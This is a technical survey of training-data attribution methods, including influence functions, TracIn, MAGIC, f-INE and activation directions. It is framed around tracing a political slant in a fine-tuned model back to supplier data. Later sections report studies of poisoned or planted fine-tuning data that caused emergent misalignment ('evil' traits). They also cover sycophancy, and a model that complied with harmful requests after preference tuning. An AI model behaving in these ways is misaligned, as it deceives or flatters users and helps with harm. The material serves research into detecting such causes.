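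Researchers could avoid the filtering problem by planting a known set of examples, but they would still have to retrain the model to check that the set had an effect. For example, Graham and colleagues' mixture of right-leaning economics answers and generic ones produced almost no shift for a method to trace. Their left-leaning mixture had a larger effect, so it would make a better test.

The study used small models and a single random seed. It warns that influence functions may lead to unwarranted blame, a risk the company runs with its suppliers.

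### Repetition and drowned-out words

People who share a political view tend to repeat the same arguments, and influence methods are less accurate when many documents repeat the same content. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, from October 2026, measured this by using LoRA to teach Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. When each fact came from a single document, TRAK found that document about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. When each fact came from fifty differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. The other gradient-based methods did poorly throughout.

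The researchers traced the problem to individual words. Only a few words in each document state the fact, but the standard score averages over the whole document, so the other words obscure their effect. The loss makes this worse because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the predicted probability rises, and a well-trained model often assigns the highest probability to the words that taught it the fact.

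They switched to the gradient of the log-odds, which doesn't shrink in this way, and scored each document by only its ten highest-scoring words or word pieces. In one test with fifty documents per fact and distracting documents in the data, a plain comparison of gradients found 1% of the right documents. It found 35% with the log-odds alone, 30% with the top ten words alone, and 100% with both. Averaged over all the tests, the two changes raised the share that six methods found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

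Some of these results also held for real facts. On an existing benchmark, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. A larger drop meant that the method had found more of the cause. At the largest deletion, using the log-odds increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Restricting the score to the top ten words made little difference this time.

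For a political leaning, the log-odds are worth trying, since they require nothing extra. The case for keeping only the top words is weaker, because a slant, unlike an invented fact contained in one or two words, may lie in an answer's tone or in which arguments it leaves out. Ten words from each answer might miss the kind of difference in style that mattered in Graham and colleagues' food-safety data. The benchmark also tested only single-token answers, while the company's problem shows up in whole paragraphs.

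### Toxic language

Toxicity resembles a political leaning more than a fact does, because it shows up across many topics. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues trained a small language model on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents that made toxic continuations more likely. They averaged the target over many toxic continuations, much as the company might average over many right-wing answers. Then they deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

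Deleting up to a tenth of the data reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half of it reduced toxicity by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Removing the documents that a toxicity classifier flagged worked better, lowering the main toxicity score by 39%, although the same classifier was used to measure the result. Averaging over many outputs was apparently not enough to isolate the trait.

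Part of the problem was that the top documents were full of common words and punctuation, which make any continuation more likely. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted each document's influence on harmless continuations, which is the same step as subtracting its influence on left-wing answers from its influence on right-wing ones. They also scored each token separately and selected about 2% of all tokens, together with their immediate neighbours. With these changes, the main toxicity score fell from 0.557 to 0.101.

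This doesn't prove that the new scores found the cause, because Coalson and colleagues trained the model to avoid the selected tokens rather than deleting them from the training data. They added a penalty whenever the model gave those tokens a high probability. Penalising toxic words would probably make a model less toxic even if those words had nothing to do with its original behaviour. In the same way, the company could move its model to the left by penalising right-wing phrases from supplier B, whether or not B had caused the shift. Only deleting the examples and retraining can test whether they were the cause. When Rosser and Lee tried this on a liberal lean, removing the flagged examples generally worked no better than removing random ones.

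The study also found that a small model could choose the tokens for a larger one with little loss, which would save the company money. But toxic language has a recognisable vocabulary, and the results from Grosse and colleagues suggest that small models pick up wording better than meaning. A small model may therefore not work for choosing tokens related to a political leaning, which can appear in topics as different as bond markets and prisons.

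### Reaching back to pretraining

All of this assumes that the cause is in the data being scored. If the model leaned before fine-tuning, the company would have to look at the pretraining data, and the ordinary formula doesn't fit, because it has only one training stage. Bao and colleagues extend it to two. A pretraining document *z* moves the pretrained weights, and the fine-tuned weights move along with them, which gives

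*I*(*z*) = −*α* ∇*f*ᵀ (*H*ₜ + *αI*)⁻¹ *H*ₚ⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where *H*ₚ is the Hessian of the pretraining loss, *H*ₜ is that of the fine-tuning loss, and the *I* inside the brackets is the identity matrix. The number *α* sets how strongly fine-tuning keeps the weights close to where they started. (Bao and colleagues leave out the constant −*α* at the front.) Real fine-tuning usually has no such term. They add it afterwards, on the grounds that the weights don't move far anyway, and in the two pairs of models they checked, the weights had moved by at most 8% of their overall size.

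They tested the method on BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million weights, by looking for the sentences behind facts the model should have learned in pretraining. With little damping, the two-stage formula beat the ordinary one, keyword search and representation similarity, but the results were still far from perfect. They didn't retrain the model in this test either, so it shows only that the method can find sentences that state a fact.

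The method has a more basic weakness when used to trace a political leaning. Scoring a whole pretraining corpus would take too much computation, so Bao and colleagues first select the documents closest in meaning to the question and compute influences only for those. If the company asked about policing, the method would rank only documents about policing and miss any other kind of document that had given the model its leaning.

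Relevance can also be misleading among the remaining documents. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model says that fortune cookies come from China. The most influential Wikipedia article, according to the formula, explains that fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that bakers in Kyoto made something very similar in the nineteenth century. The article is about the right subject, but it contradicts the answer it supposedly helped to produce. In politics, the same kind of mistake would mean attributing a model's support for lower taxes to a document that argues for higher ones.

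## TracIn and other methods that follow the training run

Influence functions start from the finished model and assume that training reached a minimum. If the company saved copies of its model during fine-tuning, it can drop that assumption and add up the effect each example had each time training used it. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach as TracIn.

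### From one training step to a score

Suppose the model trains on a single example *z* at step *t*. Plain gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on *z*, by an amount that depends on the learning rate *η*:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ − *θ*ₜ = −*η*ₜ ∇*L*(*z*)

Because the step is small, the target *f* changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights:

*f*(*θ*ₜ₊₁) − *f*(*θ*ₜ) ≈ −*η*ₜ ∇*f* · ∇*L*(*z*)

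With the contrastive target, a positive result means the step moved the model to the right. (Garima and colleagues use the loss on a test example as the target and count a fall in it as positive, so their formula has no minus sign.) On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the real change at each step.

An example's score is the sum of these changes over all the steps that used it. If every step used one example, the exact changes would add up to the total change in *f* during training. Real training computes each step from a batch, so TracIn divides each example's term by the batch size. Recomputing every step would still mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses only the saved checkpoints *θ*₁ to *θₖ*:

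TracIn(*z*) = −Σ *ηᵢ* ∇*f*(*θᵢ*) · ∇*L*(*z*, *θᵢ*)

Here is the calculation for a model with two weights and three checkpoints. The example is an answer that recommends a modest tax cut, and the numbers are invented.

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Gradient of the target | Gradient of the example's loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | (1, 1) | (−2, 0.5) | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.2 | (1, 2) | (−1, 0.2) | +0.12 |
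| 3 | 0.1 | (0.5, 2) | (−0.4, 0.5) | −0.08 |
| Total | | | | +0.49 |

At first the model is to the left of this answer, so training on it moves the model to the right. By the third checkpoint the model is to the right of the answer, so training on it moves the model back to the left. An auditor with only the last checkpoint would conclude that the example pushed the model to the left.

The formula gives a score to any text, even text the model never trained on, so a high score is not evidence that a supplier's example was in the training data.

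### What the checkpoints leave out

TracIn assumes that each checkpoint is representative of the steps around it, which is often wrong. On the digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did, because gradients become small once the loss flattens. Garima and colleagues also gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs wrong labels and used TracIn to find them. They found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more of the trucks with a later one, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. If the company's model developed its leanings on policing early and on taxes late, the choice of checkpoints could affect which answers look influential. Garima and colleagues recommend taking more checkpoints where the loss is falling fastest.

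TracIn also ignores what later training does to an example's push. A fuller formula, which Satoshi Hara and colleagues proposed in 2019, follows the push to the end of the run:

effect ≈ −*ηₜ* ∇*f*ᵀ (*I* − *η*ᴛ₋₁*H*ᴛ₋₁) … (*I* − *η*ₜ₊₁*H*ₜ₊₁) ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *T* is the number of steps in the run, ∇*f* is the target's gradient at the end, and each bracket describes how one later step shrinks or enlarges the push. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.01 in some direction, each later step removes 1% of a push in that direction, and less than 1% is left after 500 steps. If the product is 0.0001, about 95% is left after 500 steps. TracIn counts both pushes in full, so, like a comparison of gradients without the Hessian, it can rank examples in the wrong order.

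Both formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers train nearly all language models with AdamW. This optimiser keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to set the size of each update, so an example also affects later steps through the averages. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by removing an example from one training step, finishing the run and recording the change in the final model. They compared these changes with the predictions of the fuller formula and of a new version that accounts for AdamW. The table gives the rank correlations for GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text and Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on Alpaca.

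| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The Llama rows are closest to the company's case. Using the right optimiser raised the correlation by at least 74%, but at the highest learning rate it was only 0.28. Most of the remaining error comes from treating each step as linear, and this error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training.

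Scores for examples seen early are therefore the least reliable, yet Wang (2024) found in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that examples from the early and late stages of training affect the final model most. Deng and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a formula that estimates each score's error without retraining. On small image classifiers, its estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the real errors. If it works as well on language models, an auditor could use it to identify the least reliable scores.

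### Early and late examples

An example's position in the training order can determine its score. Suppose the thousand tax answers are interchangeable, the model reads them one after another, and its lean follows the earlier toy rule, 20 × *k* / (*k* + 10). The first answer moves the model 1.82 points to the right, the hundredth moves it 0.017 points and the last moves it 0.0002. These differences come only from the order of the answers.

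These step-by-step scores at least add up to the full 19.8 points, while the thousand leave-one-out effects add up to about 0.2. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage of TracIn when the data contains near copies. The company could use the total to see that the tax answers mattered as a group, but it shouldn't draw conclusions from the ranking within the group.

Panda and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a real network. They trained a small classifier on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the positions of two images of the digit 1. One image got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. They also shuffled the data in several ways and recorded which examples each method selected as influential. They measured the consistency of two selections by dividing the number of examples in both by the number in either, so two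 lists of 100 that share 50 examples score 50/150, or 0.33. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all had low consistency.

This order dependence is appropriate when the company wants to explain its existing model, because the early answers did move that model more. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes a line of research that accepts order dependence and scores each use of an example at a particular step, rather than the example itself. If the company is choosing data for its next model, the order will be different, so an example's position in the old run is just noise. The checkpoint version of TracIn ignores when training used each example, which Garima and colleagues consider an improvement for this reason. But the checkpoints still come from a run with one particular order.

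### f-INE and planted opinions

Panda and colleagues designed a method, f-INE, to cope with this randomness. They define the influence of a group of examples through a hypothetical test in which many models are trained, half of them without the group. The easier it is to tell from each model's result whether its data included the group, the more influential the group is.

An average can hide the difference that such a test detects. In their illustration, deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while deleting another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. The first deletion is better for someone who plans to retrain once, and the second for someone who plans to train many models and keep the best.

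The test can go wrong in two ways. Let *α* be the share of models trained with the group that the test classifies as trained without it, and *β* the share of models trained without the group that it classifies as trained with it. Panda and colleagues show that when training consists of many similar steps, the trade-off between the two errors comes to depend on a single number:

*μ* = Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) − Φ⁻¹(*β*)

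Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If the test makes the first error 10% of the time and the second 20%, *μ* is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. If it does no better than a coin toss, *μ* is 0.

Training hundreds of models for each group would take far too long, so f-INE estimates *μ* from checkpoints of one run. At each checkpoint, it takes a random batch of training examples that includes the group and measures how closely the batch's gradients align with the gradient of a test question. It does the same for a batch without the group. To remove trends that affect the whole run, it subtracts the alignment measured on an auxiliary model. It then finds the threshold that best separates the results with the group from those without it, and uses the *μ* at that threshold as the score.

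With this shortcut, no model is trained without the group, so the score measures how clearly the group's gradients stand out from those of other batches. The theory connecting a single step to a full run gives only an upper bound. Choosing the best threshold after seeing the numbers also tends to inflate the scores of harmless examples, so the company would have to score random groups as well to learn how high a score can get by chance.

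Panda and colleagues then tested f-INE on opinions. They started with LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions and answers, and added 100 answers with a negative slant, 50 on Joe Biden and 50 on abortion. One planted answer lists two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives, as the instruction asks, then adds that critics think they may be more about appearances than change. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the mixture with LoRA, using three random seeds, and saved 100 checkpoints per run. They measured the effect with ten two-option questions on each subject, such as how people generally view Biden's economic policy. The new model gave 40% more negative answers about Biden and 60% more about abortion than a model trained on LIMA alone.

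The baselines were random selection and LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that compares only the directions of the gradients and averages over checkpoints. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking for the Biden questions contained more than 60% of the planted Biden answers, compared with 44% for LESS. Random selection would be expected to find about 20%. f-INE also beat both baselines on abortion, and its scores varied 64% less between seeds on the measure that Panda and colleagues used.

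One planted answer, a short story in which Biden remembers a childhood in Scranton, with a few phrases about cynicism and division, suggests where f-INE's advantage came from. LESS gave it 0.04 and left it out of its top group, while f-INE gave it 2.64 and ranked it in the top 10%. Averaged over the checkpoints, batches with the story agreed with the test question about as well as batches without it. At some checkpoints, however, batches without the story agreed much better than any batch with it, and LESS's averaging hid this difference. f-INE also did worse with 60 or 80 checkpoints than with 100, which fits this explanation. But the direction of the difference is odd, because an answer that taught the slant should raise the agreement, so the high score shows that the story stood out without showing that it made the model more negative about Biden.

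The experiment is one of the few that test attribution on political opinions, but its problem is easier than the company's because the planted answers and the test questions are about the same subject. A keyword search for "Biden" would probably have found nearly all the planted Biden answers. Panda and colleagues didn't include such a baseline, and they didn't retrain the model without the flagged answers. Even on this easier problem, a reviewer would have had to read more than 200 answers to find about 30 of the 50 planted ones. A test of whether f-INE can connect finance advice with opinions on prison sentences would be more useful to the company, but nobody has published one.

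### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* avoids most of these approximations. It gives every training example an importance of 1, which multiplies the example's loss during training. The final lean score then depends on 50,000 importances, and the derivative for each one is the rate at which the score would change if that example counted slightly more. A single backward pass through the training run finds all of them:

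1. Compute the gradient of the target with respect to the final state of training.
2. Restore the state before the last step, including AdamW's running averages, and the batch that the step used.
3. Calculate how each example in that batch affected the target through this step.
4. Carry the gradient back across the step, then repeat with the step before it, adding up each example's contributions.

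With the random choices fixed, this gives the exact influence on one particular model. When the researchers deleted a random 1% of the data and retrained, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model instruction-tuned with LoRA. The predictions were also the right size, so the company could use them to estimate how much a small deletion would change its model.

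The derivatives describe small changes to the full dataset, so accuracy falls as more examples are deleted, at a rate that depends on the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAGIC's LDS on an image classifier dropped from 0.91 for deletions of 1% to 0.78 for deletions of 5%. On a small fine-tuned language model, it stayed above 0.99 for both.

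These tests deleted examples at random, so, as with datamodels, a method can have a high LDS and still make a large error on a group of similar examples. Under the toy rule, MAGIC would predict that deleting all thousand tax answers lowers the lean by 0.2 points, but the real drop is 19.8 points.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slightly larger change in an example's importance has a slightly larger effect. Many standard training setups aren't smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the examples used in those steps get no scores.

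### Many questions and long runs

One backward pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so it would take the company three to five hours. This is faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single target, but each further target needs another pass. The average contrast over all the survey questions counts as one target, while scoring 500 questions separately would take at least 1,500 hours.

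Chen and colleagues need fewer passes because one pass can handle a weighted sum of several targets. Their method, SPELL, chooses a limited number of such sums and estimates the scores for every target from the results. They tried it with 500 targets on a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple stories. The table shows the LDS for deletions of 1%.

| Backward passes | SPELL | Random sums of targets |
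|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With all 500 passes, MAGIC reached 0.995, so the savings come with a large loss of accuracy. For political leanings, the company may do better to average its questions within each issue. Twelve issues would then take twelve exact passes, or two and a half days at most.

Long training runs are a harder problem. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. In a run of 30,518 steps, the gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step back. Over the whole run, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, which is too large for a standard 32-bit number to hold, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size during the backward pass removed the overflow, but the LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, which the researchers couldn't distinguish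 from chance.

The same method worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues restarted a larger model from four saved checkpoints, trained it for 100 more steps each time and scored only the data used in those steps. The typical LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. On the smaller model, the LDS fell from at least 0.57 over 100 steps to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400.

With batches of 64, one pass through the company's data takes about 780 steps. MAGIC may still work over that many steps, since these models were learning a skill from scratch, and *MAGIC* and Chen and colleagues both got accurate results on fine-tuning. But the company should check the predictions against a few dozen retrained models before relying on them.

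Lee and colleagues also tested the alternative that needs the least compute, which compares gradients at a single checkpoint. It ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful. An auditor who judged the method by its top examples would have trusted it, because that ranking makes sense for a model learning arithmetic, but its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21.

Even the accurate scores applied only to the run they came from. When the researchers changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new rankings of individual passages correlated with the originals at 0.09 or less. Patterns across types of data did carry over between runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts each made up more than twice their overall share of both the most helpful 5% of passages and the most harmful 5%. Supplier B's answers could fill the top of the company's list simply because their effects are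 large in both directions, so an auditor should check both ends of the ranking before blaming B.

Deleting a whole type of data gave a better measure of its overall effect. After Lee and colleagues removed worked examples, the model solved none of 200 new problems, compared with an average of 148 after they removed the same number of passages at random.

### What the company has to save

All of these methods need the training examples exactly as the model saw them. They differ in what else the company must have kept.

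| Method | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Comparing gradients at one checkpoint | The final model |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and their learning rates |
| f-INE | Many checkpoints, and matching ones from a second model |
| The AdamW formula of Deng and colleagues | Weights, optimiser state, batches and learning rate for every step, or the means to recreate them |
| MAGIC and SPELL | The starting state and every batch, setting and random choice, so that the run can be replayed exactly |
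| MAGIC over a short stretch | One checkpoint with its optimiser state, and the batches that followed |

With LoRA, saving all this takes little storage. If the company trains 20 million added parameters, AdamW's two running averages for each parameter bring the total to 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes at four bytes each. A hundred checkpoints take up 24 gigabytes.

If the company kept only the final model, it can fine-tune again and record everything this time. The scores will then describe the new model, so the company first has to check that the rightward shift has reappeared.

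## Probes, concept directions and language-model judges

Methods that follow gradients through training need records that the company may not have kept. Other methods can score examples using only the data, a model the company can run and a description of the leaning. Some look for the leaning in the model's internal activity, and others ask a second language model to read the data. Most of them don't estimate how the model would have turned out without an example, so the company needs to check their scores by retraining.

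### Building a direction

A concept direction, like the one in Tam's partisan score, is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers each layer produces as it reads a text) that stands for a trait. The company can build one from the matched survey answers in its contrastive target. It runs the model on every question with the right-wing answer, records the activations at one layer and averages them. Then it does the same with the left-wing answers and subtracts:

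*u* = average activation for right-wing answers − average activation for left-wing answers

*v* = *u* / length of *u*

Because both sets contain answers to the same questions, shared features such as subject and format mostly cancel out. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes this method for traits in general. The alternative is a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell the two sets apart, whose weights serve as the direction. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) built left–right directions this way in two models with seven billion weights. It used mainly middle layers, because the early ones mostly captured vocabulary and the last ones mostly affected fluency. It also checked that the left-leaning prompts scored higher than the right-leaning ones, which is worth copying because a reversed direction would identify the wrong examples.

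A direction that separates left from right may have no effect on what the model writes. To test this, the company can add a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model is answering and see whether the answers shift. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes using the same vectors both to detect a political stance and to push a model towards one. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shifted models' politics in several languages by changing the output of attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Political directions inside a model can therefore control its answers, but the company would still need to check whether fine-tuning shifted its model along *v*.

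### Three ways to score an example

The simplest score is the projection *v* · *a*(*q*, *y*), where *a*(*q*, *y*) is the model's activation on a training question *q* with the supplied answer *y*. It measures how strongly the model represents the example as right-wing. *Concept Influence* calls this Vector Filter.

The projection difference also takes account of what the model would have written anyway. The company has the starting model answer the same question, giving *y*′, and computes

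*v* · [*a*(*q*, *y*) − *a*(*q*, *y*′)]

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). Two of the company's examples might then score as follows.

| Training example | Activation, supplied answer | Activation, model's own answer | Projection | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best arguments for a flat tax | (2, 3) | (1, 3) | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Whether a small firm should issue bonds | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1.4 | 2.0 |

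The flat-tax answer looks more right-wing, but training on it should change little because the question asks for right-wing arguments and the model would have given similar ones. The bond answer is milder but further from what the model would have written. A balanced answer can also have a positive difference if the model's own answer would have been left-wing. This is consistent with the experiments by Graham and colleagues, in which balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right.

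The third method, which gives *Concept Influence* its name, puts the direction inside the influence formula. The target is no longer the probability of some answer but the model's activation along *v* on a test text *x*:

*I*(*z*) = −∇(*v* · *a*(*x*))ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

A positive score means giving example *z* more weight would move the model's activity on *x* to the right. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which reverses the score's meaning.) The score still depends on the test text, but an example no longer gets a higher score for making particular words more likely.

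### From the full formula to a projection

The two cheaper scores are approximations of the third. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on *z* with respect to the activations at the chosen layer, and let *Jz* be the matrix that describes how those activations change as the weights change. *Jx* is the same matrix for the test text. The chain rule turns the formula into

*I*(*z*) = −*v*ᵀ *Jx* *H*⁻¹ *Jz*ᵀ *g*

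and four simplifications lead from here to the projection:

1. Leave out the Hessian. This gives −*v*ᵀ*Mg*, where *M* = *Jx* *Jz*ᵀ.
2. Treat *M* as the identity matrix. This gives −*v* · *g*.
3. Replace −*g* with *a*(*q*, *y*) − *a*(*q*, *y*′), on the reasoning that training pulls the activations from the model's own answer towards the supplied one. This gives the projection difference.
4. Leave out the model's own answer. This gives the projection.

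Step 1 can reverse a ranking, as it did in the model with two weights. Step 3 rests on intuition rather than a derivation. But step 2 discards the most information the company needs, because it treats *M*, which describes how far a change learned on one text carries over to another, as the identity. This assumes that a push learned from an answer about bonds carries over in full to a question about prisons, and the company needs to find out whether it does.

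### Tests on "evil" and sycophancy

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, and it has become a common test for attribution because researchers know which training examples are bad.

*Concept Influence*, from February 2026, used four such datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, mistaken solutions to school mathematics problems, and extreme opinions. Half of each dataset was benign and half misaligned. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture with LoRA for one pass through the data, and a judge model scored the results for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. For the two gradient-based methods, the test texts were the fine-tuned model's own replies that showed the trait most strongly. They then removed the highest-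 or lowest-scored training examples, retrained and measured the trait again.

In these experiments, the researchers measured how evil or sycophantic the model became, not whether it moved left or right. The opinions dataset does contain political survey questions, including one about whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. The benign reply to that question sets out several views, while the misaligned one cites invented leaked documents about a German plot.

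The main experiments measured the trait "evil" in Qwen. Removing the top-scored examples substantially reduced the trait, and training on only the top 10–20% could produce a more evil model than training on all the data. For insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1% with the full mixture to about 10% with only the selected part. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

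The projection methods did well on medical advice and opinions, where the bad answers resemble the trait. On the mathematics data, the simple projection sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. One misaligned solution contains an arithmetic error that doesn't look evil. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the answer doubles 48 instead of halving it.

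The ranking of methods also changed with the trait and model. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical advice datasets. In Llama, influence functions did worse than the direction-based methods, and the plain projection worked well for sycophancy on the same two datasets.

These are the times for scoring 1,000 examples, with an estimate for the company's 50,000 if time grows in proportion.

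| Method | 1,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 57 seconds | 48 minutes |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 2 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 16 hours |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 16 hours |

The last two rows don't include computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider. The projection difference takes longer than the projection because the model has to write its own answer to every training question.

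If the company switches from influence functions to projections to save time, it will probably get a different list of training examples. The three methods that use a direction mostly agreed with each other more than the two projections agreed with influence functions. Even Concept Influence and influence functions, which share the same Hessian, had correlations of only 0.37–0.45 on three of the datasets and agreed less on medical advice. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, from November 2026, found the same pattern in a larger comparison of 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods from the same family agreed moderately, but agreement between gradient-based methods and those based on internal activity was low and varied with the task.

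*Concept Influence* also grouped the examples by subject using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features that each ideally respond to one recognisable thing. The test text was a violent reply about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence favoured groups about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

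On ordinary data, the method that needs the least computation did best. The researchers fine-tuned the base model Qwen2-7B on English conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised the score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the projection rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, 67, and an evil score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in the evil score may come from training on less data, which gives the model less opportunity to change.

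### Tracing a change learned from preference pairs

In all these experiments the researchers chose the trait in advance, and in most of them they also planted the bad data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, instead started from a problem that nobody had planted. The model was OLMo 2 7B, whose training data and checkpoints are public. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused a request to spread false information about a competitor, with or without a 50-word limit. After preference tuning, it still refused the request without the limit, but complied 95% of the time when the limit was included.

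To find the cause, they built a direction from the change itself. They collected 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions that the model refused before preference tuning and obeyed afterwards. For each request, they ran both replies through the earlier model and subtracted the activations. They scored each training pair in a matching way:

*b* = average of [*a*(reply after tuning) − *a*(reply before tuning)]

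score = cosine similarity of *b* and [*a*(preferred answer) − *a*(rejected answer)]

The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the five highest-scored pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. The reverse was true in the five lowest-scored pairs. Adding *b* to the earlier model's activations also made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction, so the direction had captured this particular behaviour.

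Xiao and Aranguri then changed the training data and repeated the preference tuning. Removing the 30,000 highest-scored of about 378,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful replies by 63%, more than removing pairs chosen by a judge model or by LESS, the gradient-based method. When the fewest pairs were removed, however, the judge model and LESS both did better. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate by 78% but slightly reduced performance in mathematics. Like the penalty on toxic words that Coalson and colleagues used, swapping works well as a fix but is weaker evidence of cause than removal, because it also trains the model to refuse.

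The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair that contained an answer from any of four of the 20 language models that wrote the data. This resembles dropping a supplier, and it shows how uncertain such a decision can be. Each way of ranking the pairs produced a different set of four models. If all 20 had contributed equally, dropping four would also remove more than a third of the pairs, far more than the 8% in the other test. The preferences also came from GPT-4o's grades rather than from the four models, so the grading may be at fault.

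Scoring all the pairs cost about $30 with the activation method, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't cover building the direction. Xiao and Aranguri found their 150 requests by trying 8,000 prompts, with and without formatting instructions, 100 times each on both checkpoints, and having a model grade all 3.2 million replies. The company could spend much less, since it already knows which survey questions its model now answers differently.

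This way of building a direction suits the company's problem because it uses the shift the company observed rather than left-wing and right-wing answers written for the purpose. But the difference also includes everything else that fine-tuning changed. When Xiao and Aranguri grouped prompts and training pairs by similarity, some groups reflected formatting or wordier greetings. If the company's model now writes shorter answers as well as more right-wing ones, the direction may pick out short examples. The company could reduce this effect by subtracting the average change on non-political questions.

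### Predicting the shift before training

The company could compare preferred with rejected answers before training, since the comparison doesn't require a finished model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did this with Dolci, the public set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind the OLMo 3 models. They used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and predicted that preference tuning would strengthen them. They then tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the data and measured how its replies changed.

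Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, partly because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. One correct prediction was that the data would make the model more willing to answer unsafe requests.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, an account of the same work, describes a change that an average would hide. The researchers expected the model to become more sycophantic, but their general tests showed almost no change. The predictions pointed to a narrower problem, and after tuning, the model did flatter people who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics.

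Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in 5% of the data so that they could check the method against a known answer. One trait made the model mention goblins in about half of its replies, and the method found it, though mentions of goblins are easy to recognise. They also planted broader traits, such as formality and overconfidence. For these, removing individual flagged words from training worked less well than other remedies. A political slant is probably closer to these broader traits.

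The 90% also came from prompts in the same dataset that the model trained on, so it shows that the method can predict a model's answers to similar questions. The company worries that finance advice will change what its model writes about prisons, and this result doesn't show that the method can predict that. Goodfire also has an interest in the result because it is building the method into its own product.

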